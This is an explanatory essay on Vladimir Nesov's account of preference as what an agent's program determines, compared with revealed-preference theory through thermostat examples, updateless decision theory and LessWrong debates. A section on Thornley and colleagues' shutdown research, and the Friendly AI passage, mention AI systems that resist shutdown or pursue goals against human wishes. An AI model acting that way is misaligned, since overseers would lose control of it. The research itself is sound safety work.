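# Preference as what an agent's program means rather than what the agent does

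## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose. Most of it starts with a ranking of outcomes, the agent's preferences, which the theorist specifies in advance. Between 2009 and 2012, a few contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued about where such a ranking comes from. One answer was that an agent is a program, meaning the full text of an algorithm, and that this text determines the agent's preference much as a written sum determines its total. On this view, an agent's preference depends on far more than its record of choices, because the text also determines what the agent would do in situations that never arise, which vastly outnumber the ones that do. An agent can even have a complete, unchanging preference without knowing what it is, just as someone can have a long column of figures without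 knowing the total.

Vladimir Nesov was the view's main proponent. He developed it in posts and in long exchanges under other people's posts, chiefly with Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose decision theory provided much of the technical framework, and with Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote as cousin_it. They wanted to know how anyone could, in practice, build a powerful AI with human goals, which is partly why they talked about agents as programs. But Nesov meant the idea to apply to people too, and in one thread he extended it to mice.

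Nesov uses "preference" to mean the fixed standard by which an agent's options are better or worse, whether or not the agent knows that standard or acts on it. He warned that it has no obvious connection with what a person likes, wants or believes, and still less with what the person does. LessWrong never settled on this usage. Its wiki entry *Preference*, last edited in September 2012, defines the word as a set of attitudes or evaluations that an agent has toward an object. Nesov was one of the entry's editors, but it lists his essay "Notion of Preference in Ambient Control" only as further reading.

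### A thermostat in a cellar

A very small program can distinguish several things that everyday talk about agents treats as the same. One example is a thermostat that receives a reading of 10, 20 or 30 degrees and returns the command "heat", "off" or "cool". Heating raises the room's temperature by 10 degrees and cooling lowers it by 10. The room is a deep cellar, and the reading is 20 for as long as the thermostat operates.

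The simplest version is a list:

```
listed(reading):
    if reading is 10, return "heat"
    if reading is 20, return "off"
    if reading is 30, return "cool"
```

The device's *actual behaviour* is the outputs it gives in situations that really occur, which for years have all been "off". Its *strategy* is the complete map from every possible input to an output, including the outputs for 10 and 30, inputs that never occur in the cellar. Its source code is the text above. Any reader would guess that its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, although no line of the code mentions a target.

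Now compare a lazier program:

```
idle(reading):
    return "off"
```

Someone watching the cellar could never tell `idle` from `listed`. With three possible commands for each of three readings, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible strategies, nine of which give "off" at 20 degrees. Watching the cellar, however long, can only narrow the candidates to those nine.

A third program reaches its answers by calculation:

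```
search(reading):
    change = {heat: +10, off: 0, cool: -10}
    return the command c that makes
        |reading + change[c] - 20| smallest
```

For each command, `search` calculates the resulting temperature and its distance from 20, then returns the command with the smallest distance. At a reading of 30, heating would leave the room 20 degrees too warm, doing nothing would leave it 10 degrees too warm, and cooling would bring it to exactly 20. So `search` returns "cool", as `listed` does. The two agree on the other readings as well, so even an engineer who took both devices out of the cellar and tried every reading would find no difference. But the texts differ in how much must be rewritten to change the target temperature. Replacing 20 with 10 in `search` gives a device that keeps rooms at 10 degrees, while the same change to `listed` requires rewriting two of its three lines separately.

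Suppose, finally, that the programmer mistypes a sign and enters the effect of cooling as +10. At a reading of 30 the program now calculates that both heating and cooling would make the room hotter, and returns "off". (At 10 degrees heating and cooling tie, and the program takes the first on its list.)

| Reading | `listed` | `idle` | `search` | `search` with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
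| 10 | heat | off | heat | heat |
| 20 (the only one that occurs) | off | off | off | off |
| 30 | cool | off | cool | off |

Most people would say that the mistyped program has the same aim as `search` but a wrong figure for cooling. If they are right, an aim is not the same as a strategy, because the strategies in the third and fourth columns differ. But nothing in the code marks the 20 as an aim and the +10 as an error, so a reader could still insist that the program aims at exactly what it does.

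A strategy for three inputs is short enough to print. An agent with ten bits of input and one bit of output already has 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1024 possible strategies, a number with 309 digits. The discussions on LessWrong were about AIs and human beings, whose strategies nobody could write out or survey, and who receive only a tiny fraction of their possible inputs.

### What a program's text determines

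In computer science, the meaning of a program is called its *semantics*. Denotational semantics, which the logician Dana Scott developed, treats that meaning as a mathematical object. A program denotes a value, which for a program with inputs is typically the function from inputs to outputs. In the lecture slides *English as a programming language?*, Moschovakis stresses that this denotation is independent of any particular implementation. A machine runs the program correctly if it computes the value that the program already denotes. He adds that a program also expresses an algorithm for computing that value, and he compares the algorithm and the value to the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between the sense of an expression and the thing it refers to. In these terms, `listed` and `search` have the same denotation but express different algorithms.

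Nesov compared preference to the semantics of a program, and an agent's current opinion of its preference to what one can conclude from the source code in a finite time. He took from semantics the idea that a program's text can completely determine something that nobody has worked out yet, and in some cases something that nobody ever could. Preference in his sense cannot be the program's denotation itself, because it would then be the same thing as the strategy.

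Suppose a program of a few lines adds up the first 10^100 prime numbers and prints the last digit of the total. Its text determines exactly one correct output, but nobody is going to find that digit by running the program, because 10^100 is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof can still narrow down the possibilities. Every prime except 2 is odd, so the total is 2 plus an odd number of odd numbers, which is odd. The last digit must therefore be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9.

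This is *logical uncertainty*, which means not knowing what follows from definitions one already has, for lack of computation or proof. Unlike uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, it does not come from missing observations. A document from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes a natural way to represent it, by writing claims about programs in a formal language and then looking for a method of reasoning about those claims with probabilities. A sensible reasoner who had seen the proof above might give each of the five remaining digits a probability of about one in five, and would revise those probabilities on seeing a further proof.

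The claim that an agent may not know its own preference is about logical uncertainty. The agent is the program, so it has the definition of its preference, but it has not worked out what that definition implies. Nesov's side of the argument held that some agents can never do so, by analogy with programs that no general method can show to halt or to run forever.

### Updateless decision theory

Nesov's account developed alongside *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In UDT, an AI's decision algorithm has access to its own source code S and a string of bits X, which represents all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output string Y. Dai models the universe as a *world program* that runs S as a subroutine. For each candidate Y, the algorithm considers how the world programs it cares about would run if S returned Y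 on input X. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility, according to a utility function that assigns numbers to the ways those programs might run. The consequences it considers include purely logical ones. If another program always gives the same output as S, then fixing S's output also fixes the other's, even though neither program calls the other. No real algorithm could trace every such consequence, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies probabilities for them. He lists logical uncertainty as an open problem, along with how to translate preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about a program.

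In the usual procedure, an agent first uses its observations to revise the probabilities of the possible worlds, then picks the best action given the revised probabilities. Dai's algorithm is called "updateless" because it skips the first step. It ignores a world program only when the algorithm's output on X makes no difference there. His example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. An AI holds $100, and Omega, an imaginary being that predicts agents reliably, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the AI for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have handed over the $100 on heads.

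An AI whose code makes it pay on heads ends with nothing if the coin lands heads and $10,100 if it lands tails, an average of $5,050. An AI whose code makes it refuse ends with $100 either way. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates on this sees only a request to give up $100 for nothing, so it refuses. Dai's algorithm still counts the tails branch and pays, as long as its mathematical intuition makes Omega's prediction depend strongly enough on its choice. The tails branch shows most clearly why unrealised situations count, because there the AI never receives the input "heads", yet $10,000 depends on what its source code implies for that input.

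Dai's first version takes the input X and looks for the best output Y. A later version, UDT 1.1, compares whole strategies, or policies. The wiki on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, describes the theory in this second way, saying that the best agent is the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, as estimated from its prior beliefs. Nesov worked on another variant, ambient decision theory. According to LessWrong's summary, it replaces the mathematical intuition with first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematical proofs, and emphasises how an agent can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines.

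### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had earlier named the underlying problem *Friendly AI*. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he set out to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would produce a benevolent, or "Friendly", artificial intelligence. In the discussions of 2009 to 2012, *Friendly AI* meant a powerful AI whose goals its makers would endorse. Nesov defined the problem more narrowly as preserving human preference. He argued that a machine could understand perfectly what people want and still ignore it and use their atoms for something else, so what matters is that it shares their goals.

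A commenter under *Towards a New Decision Theory* explained the difficulty by dividing a general AI into two parts, its power to reason about consequences and its preference, and comparing it to engineering software. An engineer enters the laws of mechanics and a building plan, and the computer predicts what will happen to the building or finds the parameters that make it stand. An AI without the right preference is like such software running on a random plan, capably solving a problem nobody needed solved. With human goals, the commenter argued, nobody can type in the plan, because people use their preference all the time but it is too big for them to state. The specification is therefore in human minds, which are weak at inference, and the machines that could be strong at inference have no copy of it. One system needs both, and the commenter thought no ordinary way of writing software would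 combine them.

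## Preference as what an agent chooses

The main rival to Nesov's view identifies preference with choice, an approach economists call *revealed preference*. On this view, a shopper who takes an apple when a banana was also on offer prefers the apple, and there is no deeper fact about the preference to get wrong. The approach's great attraction is that anyone can observe choices.

### From choices to a utility function

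Economists once explained choices by the amount of pleasure, or utility, that each option would bring, but they had no accurate way to measure pleasure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to drop utility and derive the theory of consumer demand from observable regularities in choice. He succeeded only in part, as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Houthakker derived the rest in 1950 by adding further restrictions on choices. In 1967 Afriat showed how to calculate the utility that Samuelson had wanted to drop, by constructing a utility function from a finite set of choice data.

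One of these restrictions is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, someone who chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and not X from another selection that contains both. For example, someone who takes an apple over a banana must not switch to the banana because the bowl also holds cherries. If a person's choices from every possible bowl obey the axiom, each fruit can be assigned a number, such as 3 for an apple, 2 for a banana and 1 for a cherry, so that the person always takes the available fruit with the highest number. Results of this kind are called *representation theorems*. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so 100, 2 and 1 would work just as well.

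Choices between gambles determine the relative spacing of a person's utilities as well as their order. Suppose the same person is equally willing to take a banana or a ticket with a 60 per cent chance of an apple and a 40 per cent chance of a cherry. If an apple has utility 1 and a cherry has utility 0, a banana must have utility 0.6. In 1954, Leonard Savage gave a theory that derives both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their choices. Patrick Suppes gave a similar theory in *Role of subjective probability and utility in decision making* and summarized the result the two theories share, that a person prefers one decision to another exactly when its expected value is greater.

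This is a good reason to treat the approach as the default. Choices are the main evidence economists have, and if a preference is just a pattern of choice, they don't need to infer a hidden state of mind from those choices. Beck reports that the philosopher Johanna Thoma sees other advantages: economists need not take sides on how the mind works, and their theory can cover any agent that chooses consistently, whatever process produces the choices. Beck still rejects the approach, partly because *functionalism* offers the same freedom. A functionalist identifies a preference by its causal role in an agent and leaves open what mechanism plays that role.

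### What an agent would choose

A person who has never been offered a mango may still prefer mangoes to apples, so a record of past choices cannot capture all of anyone's preferences. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, therefore sets out the theory in terms of *choice dispositions*. An agent prefers X to Y if it is disposed to choose X when Y is also available, even if it never faces that choice.

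For the thermostat in the cellar, this means using the whole strategy, which separates `listed` from `idle`. So the dispositional view, like Nesov's, considers situations that never occur. The two views differ on the thermostat with the mistyped sign. At 30 degrees it is disposed to return "off", so on the dispositional view it prefers leaving a hot room alone to cooling it. On Nesov's view, "off" is only the program's answer, and it may be wrong by the program's own standard.

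False beliefs are a related problem for the dispositional view. Someone who prefers apples to bananas may still take the banana because they mistakenly believe the apple is wax. Schwarz points out that Savage's theory can handle this case by treating the option as a gamble. Taking what looks like an apple yields an apple if it is one and a lump of wax if it is not, and the person's probabilities represent their doubt about which it is.

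But the theorist must first decide how to describe the options and outcomes. Perhaps the person who took the apple wanted to leave the banana for a friend, or likes whatever is on the left, or likes apples on Monday afternoons in Paris. A coarse description rules out in advance some of the things people care about. If the description is fine enough to include them all, no option occurs twice, so the choices form no pattern. Schwarz knows of no good solution to this problem.

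Even a fully rational agent's choices may not show how it ranked the options when it began to deliberate. In *Three kinds of preference*, Schwarz imagines a choice between A, B and C after a reliable predictor has forecast the agent's decision. An agent who gives more than a 1 in 11 chance to a forecast of C initially expects more from B than from A. But as the agent leans towards B, it becomes more likely that the predictor forecast B, in which case A would bring more. Deliberation can settle only on A. An observer would record a preference for A over B, although the agent initially judged B better than A.

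Beck raises a different objection. Economists often cite preferences to explain choices, but if a preference is nothing more than the choice itself, then "she took the vegetarian dish because she prefers it" means only that she took it because she took it. Francesco Guala takes a middle position, that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can arise from many different mechanisms. His view allows for ignorance of the facts, but it gives no criterion for when an agent with true beliefs has chosen wrongly.

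### A definition for agents with an off switch

A definition of preference in terms of choice suits problems that concern only what an agent will do. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) want to train capable AI agents that will not resist shutdown. They plan to give an agent preferences only between courses of events that end in shutdown at the same time. Such an agent should pursue its goals without caring when somebody turns it off.

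On their definition, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y. It lacks a preference if it would choose at random, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. They note that behavioural definitions are common in decision theory and that this one matches ordinary speech. We say that someone who always picks X prefers it, and are inclined to deny this of someone who picks it 60 per cent of the time. Their more important reasons concern the shutdown problem. An agent that resists shutdown is dangerous because of what it does, so they can use "preference" as shorthand for behaviour. They also argue that an agent which chooses at random between early and late shutdown would, under some further plausible conditions, never give anything up to make either more likely, and resisting shutdown requires giving something up.

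The definition also allows Thornley and colleagues to train and measure a preference directly. They put simple agents in a small grid with coins to collect and a button that postponed shutdown from the fourth step to the eighth. Each time an agent repeated a shutdown time, the reward for coins collected with that shutdown time shrank, so its best policy was to mix the two. Ten agents trained this way pressed the button about half the time and scored 0.99 on a measure of randomness that reaches 1 for an even split. Ten agents with an ordinary reward pressed it almost always and scored 0.20. The first group collected a slightly smaller share of the coin value available in the time they had chosen, about 90 per cent compared with about 94 per cent for the second. Thornley and colleagues have not yet tested the method on neural networks or in richer settings, and they call part of their argument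 about advanced agents speculative.

Under a definition like this, no choice can be a mistake. If a bug made an agent walk into the button every time, the agent would count as preferring a late shutdown. That conclusion is right for an engineer worried about the off switch, but wrong for somebody who wants to copy the agent's goal into a more powerful machine, as Nesov wanted to do with human goals.

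### Whims and noise

Slepnev and Nesov argued about mistaken choices in a thread under the LessWrong post *the utility curve of the human population*. Another commenter had called expected utility the right thing to optimise, "almost by definition". Slepnev objected that no actual person's preferences have the required form. He pictured them as a graph whose points are hypothetical situations and whose arrows show which situation the person prefers. Some arrows are missing, and others run in circles. A utility function needs every pair of points to be comparable and allows no circles, so deriving one from the graph means changing it. Different methods would destroy different parts of the person's preferences, and Slepnev saw no reason to consider any one method canonical.

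When someone's choices form a circle, changing as few of them as possible does not always determine a single ranking. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Reversing the choice of C over A gives the ranking A, B, C. Reversing A over B gives B, C, A, and reversing B over C gives C, A, B. Each ranking requires changing only one choice, but each puts a different option first.

An agent that keeps circular preferences can lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

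Nesov replied that Slepnev was equating preference with choice, which is prone to whim. Slepnev answered, "Whims are all we can observe." He thought the real disagreement was over whether anyone could turn whims into something coherent in a canonical way, and he doubted that even Yudkowsky knew.

Nesov did not claim to know how to find out what people's preference is, but he argued that asking them questions is a poor way to do it, partly because the things to compare are huge formal strategies that no human could comprehend. A questioner has to replace these with a short description in English, which loses precision, and the person may then make a mistake even about the description. Nesov counted the resulting incoherence as noise, and held that noise in a signal is no reason to define the signal as including it.

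The point about size is a serious objection to the dispositional view, even if people never make mistakes. Philosophers already knew that people have preferences among things nobody can choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another. A dispositional theorist can reply that the person *would* choose one if somebody offered both. That reply fails for two strategies that each cover every input a human being could receive, because nobody could finish reading even one of them. Slepnev said that people faced with such comparisons would still reverse themselves "or just melt down". He is probably right, but a person who melts down has not given an answer, so a dispositional theorist has nothing to identify as the preference.

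Slepnev then asked for at least a conceptual way to tell signal from noise, and asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal, Platonic market price that real-world noise taints. Nesov said he did not understand market prices well enough to use the analogy, and repeated that he was not proposing a solution. He relied instead on the strong human intuition that errors exist. When he realises he has made an error, he would prefer that nobody treat his mistaken response as correct by definition. He said that questions about preference are about the correct answers, not the answers people actually give, and that some are questions no human could be asked or could answer. He thought it trivial, starting from physics, to formalise what a person would in fact answer, but called formalising correct answers "a big chunk of FAI" (Friendly AI).

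The analogy deserved a better reply than it got. We can call a thermometer's reading noisy because temperature is something other than the reading. The price of a sale, by contrast, is whatever the buyer paid. Economists can describe actual prices as departures from an equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand, but only because they have a theory of what that price is and how it depends on something besides the sales. Nesov had no comparable theory of preference.

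### Where a correct answer could come from

One way to separate preferences from errors is to average over many repetitions of the same choice. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) does this, modelling a person as choosing one option over another with a certain probability. Someone who picks X 60 per cent of the time would then naturally count as preferring X and sometimes making a mistake, whereas on Thornley's definition this person has no preference. But averaging removes only errors that vary. The mistyped thermostat returns "off" at 30 degrees every time, so more repetitions would make the error look more like a preference.

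To catch an error that never varies, one has to look at something other than the choices, and a program's text is an obvious candidate. Take another circle from the Stanford entry, in which someone chooses between boxes of Christmas ornaments that each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. The chooser takes box 1 over box 2 for its better red ball, box 2 over box 3 for its better green ball, and box 3 over box 1 for its better blue ball. In each comparison the other balls seem equally attractive. All three choices have a sensible reason, and none stands out as the mistake. But suppose the chooser is a program that stores a score for every ball and ignores any difference of less than 10 points between two balls of the same colour:

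| Box | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 165 |
| 2 | 48 | 60 | 53 | 161 |
| 3 | 54 | 49 | 60 | 163 |

Between boxes 1 and 2 the program registers only the 12-point difference in red, between 2 and 3 only the 11 points in green, and between 3 and 1 only the 10 points in blue. So it chooses in a circle: 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1. By total, the boxes rank 1, 3, 2, which contradicts two of those three choices. Changing as few choices as possible to remove the circle would never produce that ranking, because changing one choice is enough.

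An agent's choices can therefore be circular even when its standard is not. *One path to coherence*, a later LessWrong post, argues that if the agent's own preferences contained a correct answer, it would have no cycle. That follows only if the agent's preferences are whatever its choices show, which is the point in dispute.

Slepnev could still ask why the totals count as the preference and the 10-point threshold as a flaw, when both are equally part of the program. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar question about how anyone can say that a machine has malfunctioned. A different program might also compare the boxes colour by colour without storing any scores, so its text would contain no totals to identify as the preference. The Stanford entry draws a distinction between kinds of incomplete preferences that also applies to circular ones. Some incomplete preferences have exactly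 one completion, which the person could find by reflection or inference. Others have several, with nothing to settle which is right, and some have none. Nesov needs human preference to have exactly one completion, and nothing he wrote in the thread shows that it does.

A defender of dispositions could try to account for correctness by defining a person's preference as what they would choose after thorough deliberation, with full information and no errors of reasoning. Philosophers call these *ideally considered preferences*. But ruling out errors of reasoning requires a standard of correct reasoning that the person's dispositions do not supply, so the defender concedes Nesov's distinction. Fitting a goal to someone's hypothetical decisions and discarding the decisions that don't fit has the same weakness.

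### What people do when shown their own circles

Savage's theory derives utilities from choices, but he thought choices could be criticised. After reversing one of his own preferences, he wrote that he had corrected an error and that, in a subtle sense, preferences can be mistaken. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested in the laboratory whether people treat some of their own choices this way. They first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and a rule that someone picked could then make a choice for them with real money at stake. About 85 per cent wanted the standard axioms, compared with about 10 per cent for reversed versions. The participants then chose between lotteries and often broke the rules they had picked. When the experimenters pointed out a conflict, people changed their lottery choices in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the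 rule in 13 per cent. In just over a third of cases they left the conflict unresolved.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time instead of pooling them, and found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms. One was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a new experiment on 451 people replicated that finding with smaller effects. The other was transitivity, which circular choices violate. So people tend to think it is a mistake to be inconsistent in the way Slepnev described, which supports Nesov's appeal to intuition.

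It gives him only limited support, because a revised choice is still just an answer the person gave. Someone who breaks a circle by reversing a choice at random also becomes consistent, without discovering anything. The evidence would be better if people broke the same circle in the same place on different days without remembering their earlier repair. The same doubt applies to language models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Tak and colleagues, who found that models widely violate the standard axioms, including transitivity, and that models that reason more before answering comply much better. The extra reasoning may uncover an existing ranking or create a new one.

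Nesov has the stronger argument about what circular choices prove. A person can choose in circles and still have a standard by which some of those choices are wrong, and a theory that equates preference with choice cannot describe that possibility. But calling an answer noise implies that there is a signal, and Nesov could not say, even in principle, what the signal is in a human being. Slepnev was therefore entitled to keep doubting that there is one. Anyone who only wants to predict what people will buy, or whether a machine will let itself be switched off, can work with the choices and leave the question open.

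## Preference as an ordering of strategies

In 2010, Nesov suggested that a preference is an ordering of the agent's possible strategies, from best to worst, with no reference to anything outside the agent. He called this *syntactic preference*, as opposed to *semantic preference*, which orders the things that happen in the world. His proposal addressed only what kind of object a preference is, and he could not say how to find a person's preference.

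Nesov left the world out of the proposal because a goal that mentions the world relies on some description of it, which may turn out to be wrong. The omission seems perverse at first, since nearly everything people care about lies outside them.

### The ontology problem

An agent's *ontology* is the inventory of objects and states from which it builds its model of the world. The *ontology problem* is the difficulty of stating a goal about the world when this inventory may change. Several people on LessWrong seem to have noticed the problem independently, one of them in a blog post of August 2008, but de Blanc (2011) stated it formally in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent uses a model to predict and evaluate the results of its actions, and its utility function may refer to things in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the old utility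 function may have no definite meaning in the new one. De Blanc calls this a crisis. The agent has to resolve it before it can plan towards its goals, and de Blanc argues that it needs a well-defined procedure for doing so.

Some revisions leave a goal's meaning clear. The thermostat's target of 20 degrees still makes sense after the discovery that heat is the motion of molecules, because physicists can say which molecular motions amount to 20 degrees. Other revisions make the goal ambiguous. Suppose someone in 1850 wants to own as many gold atoms as possible and thinks atoms are indivisible. Physicists later find that a gold atom consists of a nucleus with 79 protons and a cloud of electrons that can come off. The original wish doesn't determine whether a bare nucleus counts, because the person who formed it had never imagined the question.

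The worst case is a goal about something that turns out not to exist. In March 2010 a commenter named whpearson asked Nesov whether a religious believer with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. A preference about the fate of the soul would have no object once the person stopped believing in souls. The commenter doubted that anyone could have a fixed preference without a fixed ontology, and pointed out that changing our ontology has improved humanity's ability to control the world.

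Even the idea of a future self may fail in this way. Another commenter imagined a teleporter that builds a copy of the traveller at the destination and destroys the original after a delay. The traveller agrees to this beforehand, expecting to wake up at the other end. Once the copy exists, the original, still standing in the machine, begins to complain. The commenter argued that many moral intuitions depend on a marker in our mental map for "me in the future". When there are two future people, the marker no longer refers to only one of them, so those intuitions become inconsistent.

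One commenter thought such trouble might come as a series of shocks, one of them perhaps from a correct theory of quantum gravity, but found a single shock plausible too. Dai hoped that a single translation would be enough, because a preference over all possible mathematical structures would cover whatever physics was discovered. Nesov thought that we would never know the true laws of the universe with certainty, so he wanted a definition of preference that would work whatever they were. He called the ontology problem a show-stopper for semantic preference, but explained that he meant only that somebody had to solve it somehow. Dai pointed out that people seem to manage when their picture of the world changes, so researchers could try to find out how and program an AI to do the same. Nesov agreed that this might work too.

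### Ontological boxing

Nesov's own solution begins by treating the agent as software on an ordinary computer. The software receives and returns strings of symbols, whatever the computer turns out to be made of. A new theory of physics therefore changes neither the list of possible strategies nor any ordering of them. Nesov called this *ontological boxing*, and its purpose is to keep unknown physics out of the definition of preference.

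For example, a device simpler than the thermostat might receive either "low" or "high" and return either "on" or "off", so it has four possible strategies. Suppose its preference ranks them A, B, C, D, from best to worst. That ranking doesn't specify what "low" measures or what "on" switches on.

The world comes back in a second step, which Nesov compared to the way logicians interpret formulas. The formula *x* ∘ *y* = *y* ∘ *x* does not say what the symbol ∘ means. It comes out true for all numbers if ∘ stands for addition and false if ∘ stands for subtraction. In the same way, someone can put the agent into a world program, which runs the agent and calculates what follows from its outputs. Here are two such programs for the small device, each of which sends it "low" at night and "high" by day:

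| Strategy | On "low" | On "high" | World program 1: a heater | World program 2: a lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | off | warm night, mild day | light at night only |
| B | on | on | warm night, stifling day | light day and night |
| C | off | off | cold night, mild day | no light at all |
| D | off | on | cold night, stifling day | light by day only |

In the first program, the ranking A, B, C, D means the agent minds a cold night more than a stifling day. In the second, the same ranking means it prefers a lamp that never goes out to one that never comes on. Nesov wanted to use all possible world programs together, without having to specify which one is the real world. Each strategy would then correspond to a set of outcomes, one for each program, and the ordering of strategies would become an ordering of those sets.

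The ranking does not record whether its owner cares about warmth or light. Someone who wanted warm nights but no wasted lamplight could not express that by ranking this device's four strategies. But the device is an extreme case, with only two inputs. A human receives enough information to tell a heater from a lamp, so a human strategy can include a different response for each, and an ordering of such strategies can reflect both concerns.

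The same reasoning applies to whpearson's question about the believer. The believer's possible strategies include one that declines cryonics whatever happens, and another that declines it until strong evidence against souls arrives and then signs up. If the second ranks higher, the believer can change their mind without changing their preference. The ranking concerns what to do given certain evidence, and it doesn't require souls to exist.

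It is harder to draw the edge of the box around a person than around software. People keep part of their thinking in notebooks and in other people's heads, and tiny physical events in the brain can affect what they think. Nesov still held that a rigid boundary around the mind was necessary. He doubted that a brain could serve as the box, but thought a simulated spaceship could. The ship's preference would then be about what should happen aboard it, for each state the ship could be in.

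A commenter defending a similar approach suggested imagining people who have always lived inside a computer simulation with no view of the outside. They build an AI and release it into a world whose physics they know nothing about. They can't give it goals about that world's contents, but they can try to make it respond to each discovery according to their own preference.

Dai objected that his preferences seemed to depend on the ultimate nature of reality. He was inclined to think that reality consists of all possible mathematical structures, but he wouldn't know what he preferred until he had worked out exactly what that meant. He asked what would happen if somebody extracted his preference before then. Nesov replied that the designers of a Friendly AI should leave such questions to the AI, which would pursue them in the same sense that Dai would. Dai might not know the answer, but he might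 know how he wanted to look for it, and that process already defines his preference, just as a program defines its output before anyone runs it.

This is a good reply as long as the process always leads to the same conclusion. But someone might care about all mathematical structures equally after hearing the arguments about them in one order, and dismiss most of them after hearing the same arguments in another. Both reactions are part of the person's strategy. Either both are correct according to the person's preference, in which case what the person comes to value depends partly on luck, or at least one is a mistake. If one is a mistake, the definition of the preference must include more than the process of discovery.

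### Preference, strategy and algorithm

Nesov had been working towards this idea since at least January 2010, when Dai asked him how he was approaching the mathematical structure of preference. Nesov replied by asking what the difference is between an agent's preference, the strategy it will follow, and its whole algorithm.

The two easiest to confuse are the preference and the strategy. Take two copies of the small device with different rankings:

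| Rank | First device | Second device |
|---|---|---|
| Best | A | A |
| Second | B | C |
| Third | C | B |
| Worst | D | D |

Both devices follow strategy A, so they return the same command for every input. Suppose a sensor fault makes "low" and "high" indistinguishable. Strategies A and D are no longer possible, because they require different commands for the two readings. The first device's highest-ranked remaining strategy is B, always on, and the second's is C, always off. Their rankings already differed before the fault, but a complete list of both devices' responses to "low" and "high" would not have shown it.

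Four strategies have 24 possible orderings without ties, and six of them put A first. The thermostat in the cellar has 27 strategies, so about 4 × 10^26 orderings share any given best strategy. Someone who knew the thermostat's entire strategy, and knew it was the best by the thermostat's own standard, would still know very little about how the other 26 compare.

An ordering also allows for mistakes. An agent that ranks A highest but follows C is making an error by its own standard. Nesov wanted this distinction between an answer and a correct answer in his argument with Slepnev. He described syntactic preference as something that lets an agent compute a strategy, with more computation giving better strategies.

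For example, suppose a program stores a ranking of four strategies, A, B, C, D, from best to worst, but examines them in the opposite order and follows the best one it has found when time runs out. It settles on C if it has time to examine two, B if it has time for three, and A if it has time for all four. Its preference is the same in each case, but the strategy it follows improves with the time available. The algorithm, the third item in Nesov's question, is the program's whole text, including the stored ranking, the order of examination and the time limit.

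The ordering has to rank whole strategies, because a ranking of single outputs would lose some of what an agent in updateless decision theory cares about. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an ordering of whole strategies can rank paying on heads above refusing, while a ranking of outputs based only on the heads branch puts refusing first.

Nesov told Dai that they ultimately wanted an algorithm they could run, but needed to understand preference well enough to know that the algorithm was based on *their* preference. The strategy a person actually follows could not serve as their preference, because it already contains the person's failures. He also suspected that nobody could infer an agent's preference from its strategy alone, because how the agent computes its behaviour probably matters too.

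### When two agents share a preference

To give a machine human preference, a builder needs to know what would count as success. In the March exchange, Nesov proposed that two agents have the same preference if they agree, on reflection, about what should be done in each *epistemic state*. He later widened this to what should be done or thought. The agents need not be equally good at finding the answer, as long as they are working on the same problem. Nesov regarded this criterion as a way out of the ontology problem because it compares the agents' verdicts and does not involve the real world.

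This criterion can miss differences between orderings. For both small devices, the right response to "low" is "on" and the right response to "high" is "off". If those are the only states, the criterion gives the devices the same preference, although their orderings differ. Adding a state in which the device receives the message "sensor broken" would restore the difference, because the first device should then return "on" and the second "off". People can be in so many states that most differences between their orderings would probably show up as a disagreement in at least one. But Nesov said that not even a superintelligence could manage only the most preferable actions. An agent that will sometimes fall short needs to know which of the available failures is least bad, so for building a machine it is better to copy the full ordering than a list of ideal responses.

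whpearson found a more basic difficulty by asking what an epistemic state includes. Would knowledge of one's own goals be part of it? Nesov said yes, everything a person is, as a mind, is epistemic state. whpearson then brought in a paperclip maximiser, the forum's standard example of a powerful agent that cares about nothing except making paperclips. If a person had everything that the maximiser has as a mind, the person would want to make paperclips. If the maximiser had everything the person has, it would want what the person wants. Each would do as the other does in the other's state, so they agree about every state, and by the same argument all agents have the same preference.

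The trouble comes from imagining the person *becoming* the maximiser. It is easier to see with a notation close to one that whpearson had already suggested. Let should(*A*, *C*) stand for what *A* holds that an agent in state *C* should do. If *A* has to take on the whole of *C*'s mind before answering, then should(*A*, *C*) is just what *C* would say, and it makes no difference who *A* is. Nesov replied that the technical statement still needed work, but that a person and a paperclip maximiser disagree about what the maximiser should do in the maximiser's state. On this repaired version, *A* keeps its own standard and applies it to *C*'s situation:

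*A* and *B* have the same preference if should(*A*, *C*) = should(*B*, *C*) for every state *C*.

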